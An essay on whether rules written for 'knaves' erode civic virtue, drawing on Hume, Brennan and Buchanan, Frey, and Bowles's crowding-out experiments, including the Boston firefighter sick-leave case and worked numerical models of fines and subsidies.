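# Do Institutions Designed for Knaves Crowd Out Civic Virtue?

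## The knave principle and the worry about it

The knave principle is that whoever writes a constitution, a statute or a set of workplace rules should write it as if everyone under it were a knave, a person who acts only from private interest and breaks any rule when they gain by it. Its defenders offer it as a precaution, and hardly any of them think people really are like that. The worry is that people who live under rules that presume the worst of them may become less willing to do the right thing unprompted. Governments, firms and fire departments all depend on a good deal of unprompted good conduct. Philosophers have argued about this for centuries, and in recent decades economists and psychologists have tested parts of it by experiment.

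The economist Samuel Bowles, in *Machiavelli's Mistake*, introduces the problem with a story from Boston. The city's fire commissioner had noticed that sick calls clustered on Mondays and Fridays. On December 1, 2001, he replaced the department's unlimited paid sick leave with a limit of 15 days, beyond which firefighters would lose pay. That Christmas and New Year's Day, ten times as many firefighters called in sick as the year before. The commissioner cancelled their holiday bonuses. The following year, firefighters claimed 13,431 sick days, up from 6,432.

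One reading is that the firefighters took the new rule as an insult. Many of them had been turning up hurt or unwell because they thought it their duty, and they stopped once the commissioner treated them as shirkers. Robert Armstrong (2016), in a review of *The Moral Economy*, the book that grew out of Bowles's draft, gives a less emotional version, in which working the holidays had been a duty until the new policy let firefighters buy their way out of it. The other reading is that the penalty was too small. Firefighters still wanted their pay, and a heavy enough fine would have filled the stations at Christmas whatever they felt about the commissioner. Bowles tells the story as a warning, but he suspects that this is true as well. He doubts that fines would work as well for the rest of the job, since it is much less clear what fine would make a firefighter brave or careful once he is in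 the building.

The local record complicates both readings. According to the Boston Municipal Research Bureau's *Time for Drug Testing for Firefighters* (2008), the union had negotiated the 15 days in a contract ratified in 2001, and other city employees had the same number. Firefighters could accumulate up to 240 unused days. Each also immediately received six days for every year of service, so a firefighter with twenty years in the department started with 120 days and was unlikely to have his pay docked. The contract also let firefighters redeem unused days, according to the Associated Press story in Firehouse, *Retired Boston Firefighters Sue For Sick Leave Pay* (2004), so they had some reason to save them.

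A July 2003 report in Firehouse, a trade publication, even describes the contract as granting paid sick days for the first time in the department's history. That is hard to reconcile with "unlimited paid sick days", unless firefighters had previously taken paid absence without anyone keeping count. The mayor described the heavy use of sick leave as abuse, while the union answered that the days were legitimate and that the city had underestimated the cost of the contract. By September the city was vowing to change what Firehouse's *Sick Day Abuses In Boston Focus Of Fire Talks* (2003) calls a "new sick leave benefit". Another possible explanation, besides the other two, is therefore that the firefighters were simply using a benefit they had won.

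Bowles and Polanía-Reyes (2012), in *Economic Incentives and Social Preferences*, a survey of fifty experiments, rightly classify the case as one of several "anecdotal accounts". Claimed sick days did double, but there is no comparison department to show why. The case is useful because both standard readings come easily and imply opposite advice for someone writing rules.

### Hume's maxim and an older disagreement

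Later writers usually quote the maxim from David Hume's *Essays, Moral, Political, and Literary* (1742), where he wrote that in contriving a government "every man ought to be supposed a knave", with "no other end, in all his actions, than private interest". Hume credited the idea to earlier political writers and called it just, but admitted it was strange that a maxim should be "true in politics, which is false in fact". He explained this by how people behave in parties and assemblies. The maxim appears in an essay on the independence of Parliament, and the knaves he chiefly had in mind were people who govern; later writers extended the argument to firefighters and taxpayers.

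The disagreement about what laws are for is much older than Hume. Aristotle held that lawgivers "make the citizen good by inculcating habits in them", in the translation Bowles (2005) quotes at the start of *Social Preferences and Public Policy*, and that legislation which does not do this fails, however orderly the city. Machiavelli, early in the sixteenth century, advised anyone founding a republic to "assume that all men are wicked", and repeated the saying that hunger and poverty make people industrious and laws make them good. Both wrote that laws make people good, but as Bowles points out, Machiavelli used "good" and "wicked" to describe conduct, while Aristotle was describing character. Machiavelli's lawgiver arranges the laws so that people with ordinary appetites act as good people would. He thought France and Spain were better governed than Italy, and credited the way those kingdoms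 were organized, since he found little goodness in their people.

Suppose the Boston commissioner had set a fine heavy enough to fill every station on Christmas Day with crews who came only to avoid it. He would have succeeded by Machiavelli's standard, but by Aristotle's he would not have started the main part of his job and might have made it harder.

The two traditions disagree about whether lawmakers should concern themselves with people's character or only with their conduct. They don't divide neatly into cynics and optimists. Machiavelli also wrote that laws need good customs if people are to observe them, and that no law can check "a universal corruption", while Hume thought the knave was a fiction.

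### What the terms mean

Civic virtue is a settled willingness to act for the public good, or to keep public rules, without being paid or forced to. A firefighter with civic virtue comes in on Christmas morning with a cold because the station would otherwise be short-staffed, while a knavish colleague calls in sick whenever nobody will check. Civic virtue and knavery are both dispositions, or lasting tendencies that hold across situations, so one shift is not enough to establish either. A man who came in that morning only because his brother was on the crew may not have that reason next time.

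Rule-writers have two broad kinds of tools, sanctions and screens. A sanction is a reward or penalty that changes a person's incentives, such as docked pay for the sixteenth sick day. A screen affects who gets into a role or which options people have once they are in it. For example, a fire academy can turn away applicants with a record of shirking, and a fire department can set a roster that leaves no room for swapping shifts.

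Crowding out is a fall in willing cooperation caused by an incentive or control. When Bowles offered his teenage children a price list for household chores, they stopped doing the chores they had been doing for free. Crowding in is a rise in willing cooperation, also caused by an incentive or control. In Juan Camilo Cardenas's experiment in rural Colombia, villagers drawing on a shared resource took 44 percent less than pure self-interest would have led them to take. With a small fine for overuse in place, the gap grew to 55 percent.

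Separability is the assumption that incentives leave moral motives unchanged and that the effects of the two add up. For example, a dutiful firefighter offered extra pay to work on Christmas would come in out of duty, as before, and also for the money. Economists have mostly made this assumption without stating it.

Bowles and Polanía-Reyes put crowding and separability into one expression. Take a person deciding how much to contribute to a public project, with a subsidy *s* on each unit she gives. In lighter notation than theirs, her reasons for giving one more unit add up to

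*r* + *s* + *v*(1 + *c* + *ms*)

Here *r* is her own material return from the project and *v* is the strength of her moral motive when there is no subsidy. The term *c* is the proportional change in that motive from the mere presence of a subsidy, and *m* is the further change for each unit of it. Without a subsidy the sum is *r* + *v*. She contributes until the sum equals the cost of the next unit. Under separability *c* and *m* are both zero. Negative values mean crowding out and positive values mean crowding in. For a knave *v* is zero, so there is no moral motive for the subsidy to crowd out or in.

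Suppose *v* is 4 and any subsidy, whatever its size, halves the moral motive (*c* = −0.5, *m* = 0). A subsidy of 1 then adds 1 but removes 2, so she gives less than before. A subsidy of 3 adds 3 and removes the same 2, so she gives more, but the increase is smaller than it would be if her moral motive were unaffected. If the subsidy is replaced with a penalty, both standard readings of Boston could be true. The firefighters could have lost part of their sense of duty, and a larger fine could still have worked.

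Bowles describes a study that bears on whether motives add up. Amy Wrzesniewski, Barry Schwartz and colleagues followed 11,320 cadets from the US Army's academy at West Point, who had filled in questionnaires about why they came. Some reasons were intrinsic, such as wanting to be an army officer, and some were instrumental, such as getting a better job. Strong instrumental reasons went with a better chance of becoming a commissioned officer among cadets with weak intrinsic reasons, but with a worse chance among those whose intrinsic reasons were middling or strong. If the motives were separable, strong instrumental reasons would have helped all the groups alike. The study therefore counts against separability as a general assumption. It provides little evidence about crowding out by a rule, because it measured correlations among motives the cadets brought with them, not the effect of introducing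 an incentive.

### Four claims that need separate evidence

A critic who says that rules for knaves "backfire" may mean that an incentive works less well than expected, that it makes behaviour worse, that it changes what people value, or that it has one of these effects on people who hold power. Writers conflate these claims, but evidence for one is not evidence for the next.

An incentive that works less well than expected may still be worth having. Irlenbusch and Ruchala had 192 German students contribute to a common pot, in some rounds with a bonus for whoever gave most. Purely selfish players would have given 25 units without a bonus and 50 with a high one, a rise of 25. The students gave about 37 without a bonus and 53 with the high one, a rise of 16. Bowles and Polanía-Reyes count this smaller rise as crowding out, and by their definition it is. But someone who cared only about the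 size of the pot would still have wanted the high bonus, provided it didn't cost too much.

A stronger claim is that the incentive leaves behaviour worse than no incentive would. In the expression above, this requires the loss in moral motive to exceed the whole subsidy. *When Bonuses Backfire* provides firmer evidence than the Boston case, from a field experiment on almost the same subject. The researchers randomly assigned apprentices in 232 stores of a retail chain to a money bonus for good attendance, a bonus in time off, or neither. After a year, neither bonus had systematically reduced absence, and the money bonus had raised it by around 50 percent, more than five extra days per employee. Random assignment rules out the alternative explanations possible in the Boston case, such as a new contract introduced at the same time.

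Even so, that result doesn't show whether the apprentices had come to care less about turning up. They might have gone back to their old habits once the bonus ended. Bowles and Polanía-Reyes give the example of their own diet while living in Italy, where they ate far more pasta than at home. If their tastes had changed, and not just their situation, they would keep eating that much pasta after returning to Santa Fe and Bogotá. The corresponding test for incentives is to remove the incentive and see whether its effect lasts. In the notation above, *c* and *m* describe what happens to a motive while the incentive is present, and a change in values is a change in *v* itself. Experimenters seldom have enough time to observe such a change. Bowles and Polanía-Reyes treat an effect that outlasts its incentive as consistent with changed values, but add that other explanations are usually possible.

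Hume was writing about people who hold power, but nearly all the evidence so far concerns students, employees and villagers. Guus Dix (2017), in *Incentivizing Wisely*, a sceptical review of Bowles's book, doubts that games among students reveal much about organizations or states. Drawing conclusions about legislatures from such games is harder still. Legislators help to write the rules that bind them, they are few and have competed for the job, and a knave among them can do much more damage than a firefighter who skips a shift. Distrust may weaken their civic virtue, as it may have weakened the firefighters', but showing that would take evidence about officeholders.

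Which of three positions a rule-writer finds attractive will depend partly on how much of this they believe. Defenders of the knave principle would write rules that work even if everyone under them is a knave, and treat any virtue people have as a bonus. In *A Constitution for Knaves Crowds Out Civic Virtues*, Bruno Frey (1997) wants a constitution that is strict enough to deter exploitation but fundamentally conveys trust to both politicians and citizens. Others would economize on virtue by arranging institutions so that good results need less of it, or so that the virtue people have is used where it matters most, without presuming that they have none.

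## The case for designing rules for knaves

Most defenders of the knave principle accept that plenty of people are honest, so they have to explain why a rule-writer should ignore this. Hume points to what happens to honest people when they act in groups. Later defenders have relied more on the damage a dishonest minority can do, and one recent defender argues that strict rules improve politicians' characters.

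### Honest members, knavish assemblies

Hume, in *Of the Independency of Parliament*, calls honour "a great check upon mankind", but he thinks it works much better on people acting alone. A man who cheats his neighbour has to live with the neighbour's opinion of him, but one who cheats for his party can count on his own side's approval and "soon learns to despise the clamours of adversaries". Hume concludes that people will go further for a party than for themselves.

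Farrant and Paganelli (2005), in *Are Two Knaves Better Than One?*, put this in economic terms. When one member of a party cheats, the disgrace falls on all of them, so in a party of 300 the cheat bears about a three-hundredth of it. Hume's mechanism differs slightly, because his partisan has friends telling him he did well, whereas diluted blame would still leave him slightly ashamed.

Assemblies make matters worse because they decide by majority. If 51 members of a 100-member senate vote for an interest they share and 49 vote for the public good, the senate will pass the same laws as one made up of 100 knaves. Hume's conclusion depends on the claim that self-interest will always sway the majority, which he makes in passing and doesn't argue for. It also depends on the majority sharing the same interest, because 51 members with 51 separate private interests aren't a majority for anything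 unless they trade votes.

The assumption that every man is a knave can therefore be false of an assembly's members and still be the right one to make about the assembly. But this reasoning doesn't apply to everyone who lives under rules. A Boston firefighter deciding whether to call in sick isn't voting, and his own crewmates suffer if he shirks, so sick-leave rules designed for knaves need a different justification from Hume's.

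Hume advised constitution-writers to look at the separate interest of each body in the government and ask whether the division of powers aligns that interest with the public's. He was puzzled that Britain's House of Commons had not taken over the powers of the Crown and the Lords, as an ambitious body would be expected to. The Commons controlled the money, the king's veto had become "little better than a form", and the Lords could not stand without the Crown's support. Hume argued that the members' own interests held the Commons back. The Crown had offices to give away, and members who hoped for one did not want the Crown to lose its power. His opponents called this corruption. Hume defended it as far as it rested on offices and honours, but he did not defend private bribery.

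Farrant and Paganelli read this as knavery checking knavery, with the greed of each member restraining the greed of the House. They call it a second-best argument. Nobody can eliminate knavery, and eliminating part of it, such as the hunger for office, may weaken the only check on the rest. That seems right, but they also say that Hume relied "exclusively on knavery", which is hard to reconcile with his text. He wrote that the Crown gets its way "when assisted by the honest and disinterested part of the house". His solution therefore needed some members with civic virtue as well as the office-seekers, and he took it for granted that the House had some.

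The legal scholar Adrian Vermeule and the political theorist Paul Sagar have argued that Hume was more moderate than his famous sentence suggests and did not think virtue irrelevant. The rest of the essay supports this reading. In much of it, Hume criticizes party writers for treating any dependence of Parliament on the Crown as an attack on liberty, when they should have asked how much dependence was too much. He thought this a hard question, partly because kings and ministers differ in ambition, ability and courage, so that a power "too great in one hand, may become too little in another". If he had believed all rulers were equally knavish, the question would have been much easier.

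The writers of the American constitution knew the maxim well. Alexander Hamilton cited it using a passage from Hume's essay, as the National Constitution Center notes. James Madison gave the idea its best-known form in *Federalist* 51 (quoted in Wendt 2026, *The Conduct of Politics*). He wrote that government would need no controls if angels governed, but since men govern, the constitution must first enable the government to control the governed and then "oblige it to control itself". He regarded dependence on the people as the primary control, but thought experience had shown the need for "auxiliary precautions", such as dividing power between rival branches.

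James Mill went further in 1820. According to Farrant and Paganelli, he modelled government as a slave driver that takes everything above subsistence, and he rejected Hume's balance of interests because he assumed that one party would always prevail. His son John Stuart Mill made a more careful claim in *Considerations on Representative Government* (1861). He wrote that constitutional government has to assume that the holders of power will abuse it, not because they always do, but because that is the natural tendency of things. Most modern defenders hold the son's version.

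### Why the worst officials count for more

In *The Reason of Rules*, the economists Geoffrey Brennan and James Buchanan (1985) defend this precaution by distinguishing between predicting behaviour and choosing rules. Predicting what officials will do under existing rules requires an accurate picture of the average official, but they argue that choosing between sets of rules may require a more pessimistic one.

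Brennan and Buchanan's chapter *Modeling the Individual for Constitutional Analysis* gives the example of hiring a builder. A householder asks about the reputations of several builders and chooses one she trusts. Her lawyer then drafts the contract as if the builder were a rogue, because the contract is there in case he turns out to be one. This shows how a drafter can assume knavery without believing in it. The example also partly supports the other side, since the householder judged the builders' characters before the lawyer started work. Brennan and Buchanan say that whether she should have a formal contract at all depends on what it costs.

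Rules that restrain knaves also have drawbacks. Brennan and Buchanan discuss a proposal from the early 1980s to amend the US Constitution to require a balanced budget. Such a rule would stop politicians from running up deficits to win votes, but it might also stop a far-sighted government from steadying the economy. A defender of strict rules has to explain why the first effect matters more than the second.

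Brennan and Buchanan answer that harm grows faster than abuse. Suppose half of all monopolists charge the most profitable price and the other half, out of public spirit, charge the competitive price. The best single prediction of a monopolist's price is halfway between the two. But with a straight-line demand curve, the loss to society rises with the square of the output a monopolist withholds, so a monopolist charging the halfway price would do only a quarter of the full damage. The true average is half the full damage, because half the monopolists do full damage and the others do none, so judging monopoly by the average monopolist would miss half the harm.

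The same arithmetic applies to officials. Suppose that the harm an official does equals the square of what he takes, that 90 percent of officials take 1, and that the other 10 percent take 10. Average harm is then

0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 100 = 10.9

The average official takes 1.9, and if everyone took exactly that, average harm would be only 3.61. Suppose a new rule caps the take at 4. The decent officials still take 1. The knaves take 4 and do harm of 16 each, down from 100, so average harm falls to 2.5.

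Critics of the knave principle would expect some decent officials to resent the cap and start taking all it allows. If a share *q* of them do, average harm becomes

0.9 × [(1 − *q*) × 1 + *q* × 16] + 0.1 × 16 = 2.5 + 13.5*q*

Average harm doesn't get back to 10.9 until *q* reaches about 0.62, so the cap helps unless it corrupts more than about 62 percent of the decent officials. If it corrupts half of them, the average official takes more than before, 2.65, but average harm is still lower, at 9.25. A researcher who measured only average honesty would report that the cap had backfired, even though it left the public better off.

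The 62 percent figure depends heavily on the assumptions. If harm were proportional to what officials take, the cap would stop being worthwhile once it corrupted 22 percent of decent officials. Brennan and Buchanan infer from downward-sloping demand that harm grows faster than the amount taken, since each further unit people lose of something they value matters more to them. That reasoning suits monopoly and overspending, but it is less convincing for a judge who sells verdicts, because the first sale may do most of the damage to public confidence in the court.

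Whether the cap helps also depends on the share of knaves. If 2 percent of officials take 10 and the rest take 1, the cap does more harm than good once it corrupts about 11 percent of the decent officials. If more than about 15 percent are knaves, the cap helps even if every decent official starts taking 4.

The example also assumes that someone enforces the cap at no cost, that it blocks nothing useful, and that the only harm a resentful official can do is to take more. The last assumption favors the cap, because resentful officials can also stop doing good that no rule requires, and a cap can't prevent that. Some of the Boston firefighters, for example, had been coming to work hurt or unwell, though no rule required it. If each decent official does unrequired good worth 10, and those whom the cap corrupts stop doing it, the break-even share falls from 62 to 37 percent.

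Vermeule accepts that precautions against abuse serve a purpose but objects to considering only the risks they guard against. In *Optimizing Constitutionalism*, he defends what he calls the mature position, that the people writing a constitution should consider all the relevant risks, including those a precaution itself creates. *A Fox in the Hedges*, a review of his work, explains that he tests precautions for futility, jeopardy and perversity. A cap that nobody enforces is futile. One that blocks useful spending puts another good in jeopardy, and one that corrupts more than 62 percent of the decent officials is perverse, because it increases the harm it was supposed to reduce.

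Disproportionate harm also doesn't justify treating every official as a knave. If all officials were alike and together did the same harm as the mixed group, each would take about 3.3, which is well above the true average of 1.9 but far below 10. Brennan and Buchanan claim only that the right model lies "somewhat closer to the worst-case pole" than the average does, though they add that something near the pure profit-maximizer may be justified in practice. A rule-writer who knew the whole distribution could add up the harm directly, without assuming a typical official.

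Brennan (2000), in *Trust, Adjudication and the Quis Custodiet Problem*, later called the method that he and Buchanan had defended "unduly restrictive" and doubted that the knave sentence represents Hume's views. He preferred Hamilton's remark in *Federalist* 76 that assuming "universal venality" is almost as great an error as assuming universal rectitude, though Hamilton had himself borrowed the knave maxim.

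### Protecting the decent from the rest

Brennan and Buchanan also reverse the worry about crowding out, arguing that a few knaves can make a mostly decent population behave knavishly. They take the argument from Thomas Hobbes, who observed that because people cannot tell the wicked from the righteous, even the honest have to be on their guard. Suppose two people each choose whether to cooperate. A player gains one dollar by acting selfishly if the other cooperates, and twenty if the other is selfish too. A player who values each dollar the other receives at ten cents will give up the one dollar but not the twenty, so he cooperates only if he expects the other to. On Brennan and Buchanan's figures, he has to expect nine people in ten to cooperate.

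The decent people in this account are conditional cooperators, who contribute to a common good as long as they believe that most others do. A rule that restrains the few knaves could reassure the decent people and so crowd in cooperation. But this would work only if they believed the knaves were now under control and did not conclude that there were more knaves than they had thought.

Brennan and Buchanan add that politics is likely to attract more than its share of knaves. If a government auctioned a monopoly, the highest bidders would include whoever meant to exploit it most. Brennan and Buchanan expect political office, similarly, to draw the people who most want power over others. If they are right, the share of knaves in office could pass 15 percent, the point at which the cap in the example can't do worse than the alternative. But they offer no figures, and the comparison with an auction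 is loose because voters don't have to give an office to the candidate who wants it most.

Someone also has to write the cap, enforce it and leave it in place. Farrant and Paganelli object that Buchanan needs selfless people to do this, though he assumes there are none. They contrast him with Hume, whose model was a British constitution that grew out of centuries of conflict between self-interested parties. In *The problem of low expectations and the principled politician*, Schmitt (2022) finds that Buchanan also doesn't explain what a politician should do when protecting a good rule would go against his own interests. Schmitt thinks constitutions decay unless some politicians are already committed to fair play.

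Voters can abandon a good rule too, and for respectable reasons. In the model used in *Can political gridlock undermine checks and balances?* (2023), voters choose between checks and balances and special powers for the executive. Some politicians always propose the status quo, whatever the circumstances. A public-spirited voter who believes reform is urgent has reason to choose special powers when the legislature includes such politicians.

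This problem limits how widely anyone can apply the knave principle, but it doesn't defeat it. A rule-writer can treat any given official as a possible knave, but if she treats all of them as knaves, including the judges who enforce the rules and the legislators who can repeal them, she needs something like Hume's arrangement, in which members of Parliament protect the constitution because they want jobs from the Crown. Even Hume counted on some honest members to help.

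### Does politics make knaves anyway?

Frey and Bowles object that controls and incentives weaken the motives they are supposed to support. In 2023 the political philosopher Brian Kogelmann replied that anyone who wants virtuous politicians should write constitutions for knaves. He argues first that politics produces knaves under any constitution.

The critics believe that people lose the will to act well when others monitor them, show distrust of them or appeal to their self-interest. Wendt argues that politicians face all of this whatever the constitution looks like. They have to win elections and satisfy their parties. Rivals and journalists accuse them of bad faith, and lobbyists offer them favours. So removing constitutional constraints would still leave politicians exposed to the other pressures that, on the critics' view, weaken their virtue.

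The description of political life is hard to dispute. According to *Politics and Moral Character*, trying to stay in office must count as a political activity in any political system. But the conclusion doesn't follow from the description alone. Even if politics already wears down virtue, strict rules could wear it down further, and Kogelmann's argument works only if that extra damage is small.

Whether the further loss of civic motivation is small depends on how crowding out works. Suppose controls affect motives as subsidies do in Bowles and Polanía-Reyes's expression. If most of the loss comes from the mere presence of a control (*c*), a politician who has been through one election campaign has already suffered most of it, and a second legislative chamber will add little. If most of the loss grows with the amount of control (*m*), each new rule adds to it. Kogelmann's argument works only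 in the first case. It also concerns elected politicians, whereas judges and civil servants who never have to campaign, and especially firefighters, may arrive with motives that politics hasn't yet worn down.

Kogelmann also claims that constraints cultivate virtue. He follows Aristotle in holding that people become just by doing just acts. Constraints give politicians a reason to act as a virtuous politician would, and he argues that repeating these acts makes them a habit. Wendt reports three examples. Legislators get used to compromising because a second chamber and an executive veto force them to. They learn restraint from having limited and enumerated powers, and they learn to respect the constitution from judicial review.

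Institutions that make people act well may not give them the disposition to act well. A senator who compromises because the other chamber can block her bill may come to value compromise, or she may just become good at bargaining. We could tell which by seeing what she does when her party controls both chambers and the presidency, and nobody can force her to compromise. Under judicial review, legislators might even learn the opposite of what Kogelmann hopes, voting for whatever is popular and leaving the constitution to the judges. Experiments on whether firm rules build lasting habits provide more direct evidence than these examples.

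The United States has all of the devices on Kogelmann's list, but he can hardly point to it as a success. Buckley (2024), in *The Patriot President*, argues that the framers wanted their Constitution to promote civic virtue and failed, and he blames its bad incentives for the country's poor scores on international measures of public integrity. Law & Liberty's *Political Institutions Can't Foster Virtue, They Can Only Channel Vice* counters that the framers never expected institutions to foster virtue and meant only to put vice to use. Neither view refutes Kogelmann, since American politicians might have been worse without the constraints.

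His two claims are also in tension. He argues that politics makes knaves because outside pressure weakens virtue, but that constitutions make politicians better because outside pressure strengthens it. He could reasonably answer that the effect depends on what the pressure rewards, since lobbyists and elections often reward pandering while a second chamber rewards compromise. But that answer weakens his claim about politics in general, because an election that rewarded honesty would then build virtue, and a constitutional rule that rewarded the wrong conduct would destroy it.

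Wendt concludes that the worry about crowding out "seems overblown", but he does not endorse a constitution written entirely for knaves. He points out that rules can stop politicians from doing wrong but are much less help in finding the right thing to do, and much political work consists of judgments that no rule can reward. For example, a second chamber can make a senator compromise on a budget, but she still has to decide what is worth giving up.

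## The case that distrustful rules weaken public spirit

Brennan and Buchanan's case for strict rules depends on how many decent people those rules corrupt, a number they leave open. Bruno Frey and Samuel Bowles have each tried to explain why a rule would corrupt anyone, Frey drawing on the psychology of motivation and Bowles mainly on economic experiments. Both worry about rules designed for knaves but would replace them with different things.

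### Frey's theory

Frey, Stutzer and Benz (2001), in *Trusting Constitutions*, concede that strict rules stop some knaves, but object that a rule-writer who prepares for the worst case forgets the average citizen, who is honest about taxes more from conscience than from fear of an audit. Their theory concerns intrinsic motivation, the wish to do something for its own sake, which they take to include civic virtue.

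Suppose a town starts sending inspectors to check that residents have cleared the snow outside their houses. One resident has always done this willingly. If she feels that the inspections control her, she has two sufficient reasons to shovel, her own and the inspections. Social psychologists call her "overjustified". She can't get rid of the inspections, so she stops relying on her own reason and shovels because of them. She may also conclude that the town never noticed her good will, which lowers her self-esteem and makes her care less about the job. If the town had thanked residents and lent out shovels, she might have felt supported, and her own motive would have grown stronger.

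The theory covers commands as well as payments and fines, because an intervention's effect depends on how people perceive it. This makes the theory hard to apply, since one resident may take an inspection as an insult while her neighbour takes it as a sign that the town values clear pavements. A rule-writer therefore needs a way to predict the reaction, and Frey and colleagues offer two conditions for doing so, participation and closeness.

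People tend to feel controlled by a decision they merely have to obey and respected when they took part in making it. Bowles and Polanía-Reyes describe an experiment that fits this. Jean-Robert Tyran and Lars Feld had Swiss students contribute to a common pot under a mild penalty for giving too little. The penalty had no significant effect on average contributions when the experimenters imposed it, but students complied much better when they had adopted it by vote. The vote may not have worked in the way Frey supposes, though, because students could also learn from a majority for the penalty that the others disapproved of free riding.

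Under the closeness condition, control does more damage when the two sides deal with each other directly and communicate more. David Dickinson and Marie-Claire Villeval found something like this among French students playing employers and employees. Employees worked substantially harder under less monitoring if they stayed paired with the same employer, the two could communicate, and the employer's earnings depended on the employee's effort.

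The role of closeness fits awkwardly with a theory about constitutions, because most citizens never meet the people who wrote theirs, while a fire commissioner works with his crews. If control hurts more in close relationships, constitutional limits should do less damage than a suspicious boss. Frey could answer that citizens meet the state through its officials. He and his colleagues contrast two ways of collecting income tax. A trusting government lets citizens declare their own income and has to prove its case if it doubts them. A distrusting one withholds tax from their pay and makes them prove that they are owed a refund. Citizens can easily feel that difference, but a country could switch from one system to the other by ordinary legislation, without changing its constitution.

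Frey and colleagues also claim that the loss can spread to areas no rule touches. The resident who has stopped caring about the pavement might stop helping at the school fair too. If so, a rule could get the snow cleared and still leave the town worse off, and an evaluation of snow clearing would not detect the harm. The evidence they cite is thin. Stephen Knack found that in the United States changes in voter turnout, charitable giving and other kinds of cooperation moved together. That suggests a common source, such as weakening civic norms, but it doesn't show that a rule in one area caused the decline in another.

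### Bowles's four mechanisms

Bowles criticizes the assumption of separability, the idea that incentives leave moral motives unchanged. If that idea is right, designing institutions for knaves is a precaution that does little harm, but if it is wrong, the precaution can weaken people's virtue. Bowles warns that policies that assume everyone is selfish may make that assumption "more nearly true than it might otherwise be". Hume could admit that his maxim was false in fact and still recommend it, but only if acting on it does not make it truer.

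Bowles and Polanía-Reyes suggest four mechanisms by which separability can fail: bad news, moral disengagement, loss of autonomy and changed learning.

An incentive can reveal something unflattering about the person who sets it, such as that an employer is greedy or thinks her staff are lazy. In one experiment, people returned less money to a partner who had threatened to fine them than to one who could have made the threat but chose not to.

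This mechanism should be weaker for general rules than for targeted ones. Brennan and Buchanan's builder knows that lawyers draft every contract as if the builder were a rogue, so he has little reason to feel insulted by his own. A constitutional limit that binds all future officials likewise gives each of them little reason to feel personally distrusted. Boston's firefighters had more reason to take offence if they believed that the commissioner had imposed the sick-day limit because he suspected them of faking illness on Mondays.

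Incentives can cause moral disengagement even when they don't insult people. People look for clues about what kind of situation they are in, and they may take an incentive as a sign that this is a situation for calculating their own advantage. A team of anthropologists and economists tested people in fifteen societies, from hunter-gatherers to American students. In the simplest game, one player divides a sum of money with a passive recipient. In another version, an onlooker can pay to fine a divider who seems stingy. Under the threat of a fine, dividers gave significantly more in only two of the fifteen societies and significantly less in four. In Accra, they gave 30 percent less.

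Without the fine, Christians and Muslims gave 23 percent more than people with no world religion. With the fine, that difference almost disappeared, and a divider's own economic needs mattered much more. Bowles and Polanía-Reyes infer that the fine made religious teaching seem irrelevant to the decision. That is a reasonable reading, but everyone played the game with the fine last, so some of the change may have come from having already played two other games for money.

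Loss of autonomy comes closest to Frey's idea of control. Felix Warneken and Michael Tomasello found that children under two eagerly helped an adult reach an object, but helped 40 percent less often after the adult rewarded them with a toy. The toy was unlikely to have insulted the children, so Bowles and Polanía-Reyes think it turned helping from a choice into compliance. They add that close supervision and arbitrary deadlines have a similar effect on activities people enjoy. If they are right, even a well-meant incentive can do harm, and explaining it better may not help.

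Incentives may also change how people learn their values in the first place. In a model by Sung-Ha Hwang and Bowles, people adopt the values that seem to pay and the values they think most others hold. Paying people to help makes the second thing harder to judge, because an onlooker can't tell a generous helper from one who did it for the money. Suppose 70 percent of a population is civic-minded, and a subsidy leads onlookers to underestimate that share by 30 percent. They will then see

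0.7 × (1 − 0.3) = 0.49

Civic-minded people now look like a minority, so pressure to conform works against them. But the subsidy also helps them by making civic behaviour less costly, so the net effect can be positive or negative. People underestimate civic-mindedness more where it is more common, because there are more good motives to mistake for selfish ones.

Bowles and Polanía-Reyes acknowledged in 2012 that no experiment had yet tested this learning model. They also warned that few experiments were designed to separate the mechanisms and that many results fit more than one. The differences between mechanisms matter to a rule-writer because they affect what she should do about a fine. She can remove bad news by having someone disinterested set the fine and counter moral disengagement by explaining its purpose, but loss of autonomy may be a reason not to have the fine at all.

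### When a fine backfires

A fine can cause both kinds of loss in Bowles and Polanía-Reyes's expression, the one from its mere presence (*c*) and the one that grows with its size (*m*). Suppose a citizen willingly contributes 6 units to a common project when nobody fines her for holding back. A fine of size *f* would add *f* to her contribution if her motives stayed the same. But suppose that any fine at all removes 3 units of her willing contribution, and that each unit of the fine removes another 0.4. She then contributes

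6 + *f* − 3 − 0.4*f* = 3 + 0.6*f*

| Fine | Contribution if motives were unaffected | Willing part that survives | Actual contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| 1 | 7 | 2.6 | 3.6 |
| 5 | 11 | 1 | 6 |
| 7.5 | 13.5 | 0 | 7.5 |

A fine below 5 lowers her contribution, and a fine above 5 raises it. At exactly 5 she contributes as much as she did without a fine, so an observer who looked only at her total contribution would think the fine had no effect, even though it has removed five-sixths of her willing contribution.

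Her willing contribution falls to zero at a fine of 7.5. For larger fines, the formula implies that she gives less than a knave, who contributes the full *f*. That could happen if heavy fines made her spiteful. Otherwise her willing contribution stays at zero and she behaves exactly as a knave would, so the rule-writer who assumed she was one sees no evidence to the contrary.

Small fines do the most harm when most people are decent. A fine of 1 raises each knave's contribution by 1 and lowers each decent citizen's by 2.4, so it increases the total only if more than about 70 percent of people are knaves. A fine of 8 makes everyone give 8, more than either group gave before. A defender of the knave principle could therefore accept the whole model and conclude that rules for knaves should be severe.

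Bowles and Polanía-Reyes similarly conclude that crowding out can be a reason to use more incentives. They are replying to Richard Titmuss, the social policy scholar who argued in *The Gift Relationship* that paying for blood would drive out donation, and who thought crowding out was a reason to use fewer. A doctor who finds a drug weaker than expected may likewise raise the dose or stop prescribing it. In the example, a planner who wants contributions of 9 and assumes separability sets a fine of 3, and gets only 4.8. Once she understands the citizen's response, she has to triple the fine to 9 to reach her target. If contributions of 6 would have been enough, she should set no fine.

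Bowles and Polanía-Reyes suggest that this choice could lock a society into one of two self-sustaining patterns. Where civic virtue is common, governments have reason to use incentives sparingly, and teaching civic virtue is effective because little crowds it out. Where governments rely heavily on incentives, teaching civic virtue achieves less, so governments have less reason to do it. People in either society could become convinced that their own view of human nature was correct.

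The numbers in the example are invented, but experiments have found a similar pattern. James Heyman and Dan Ariely asked people how willing they would be to help a stranger load a sofa into a van. A small payment made them much less willing than no payment, while a moderate one made them more willing. Bowles and Polanía-Reyes estimate that the mere presence of payment reduced willingness by 27 percent.

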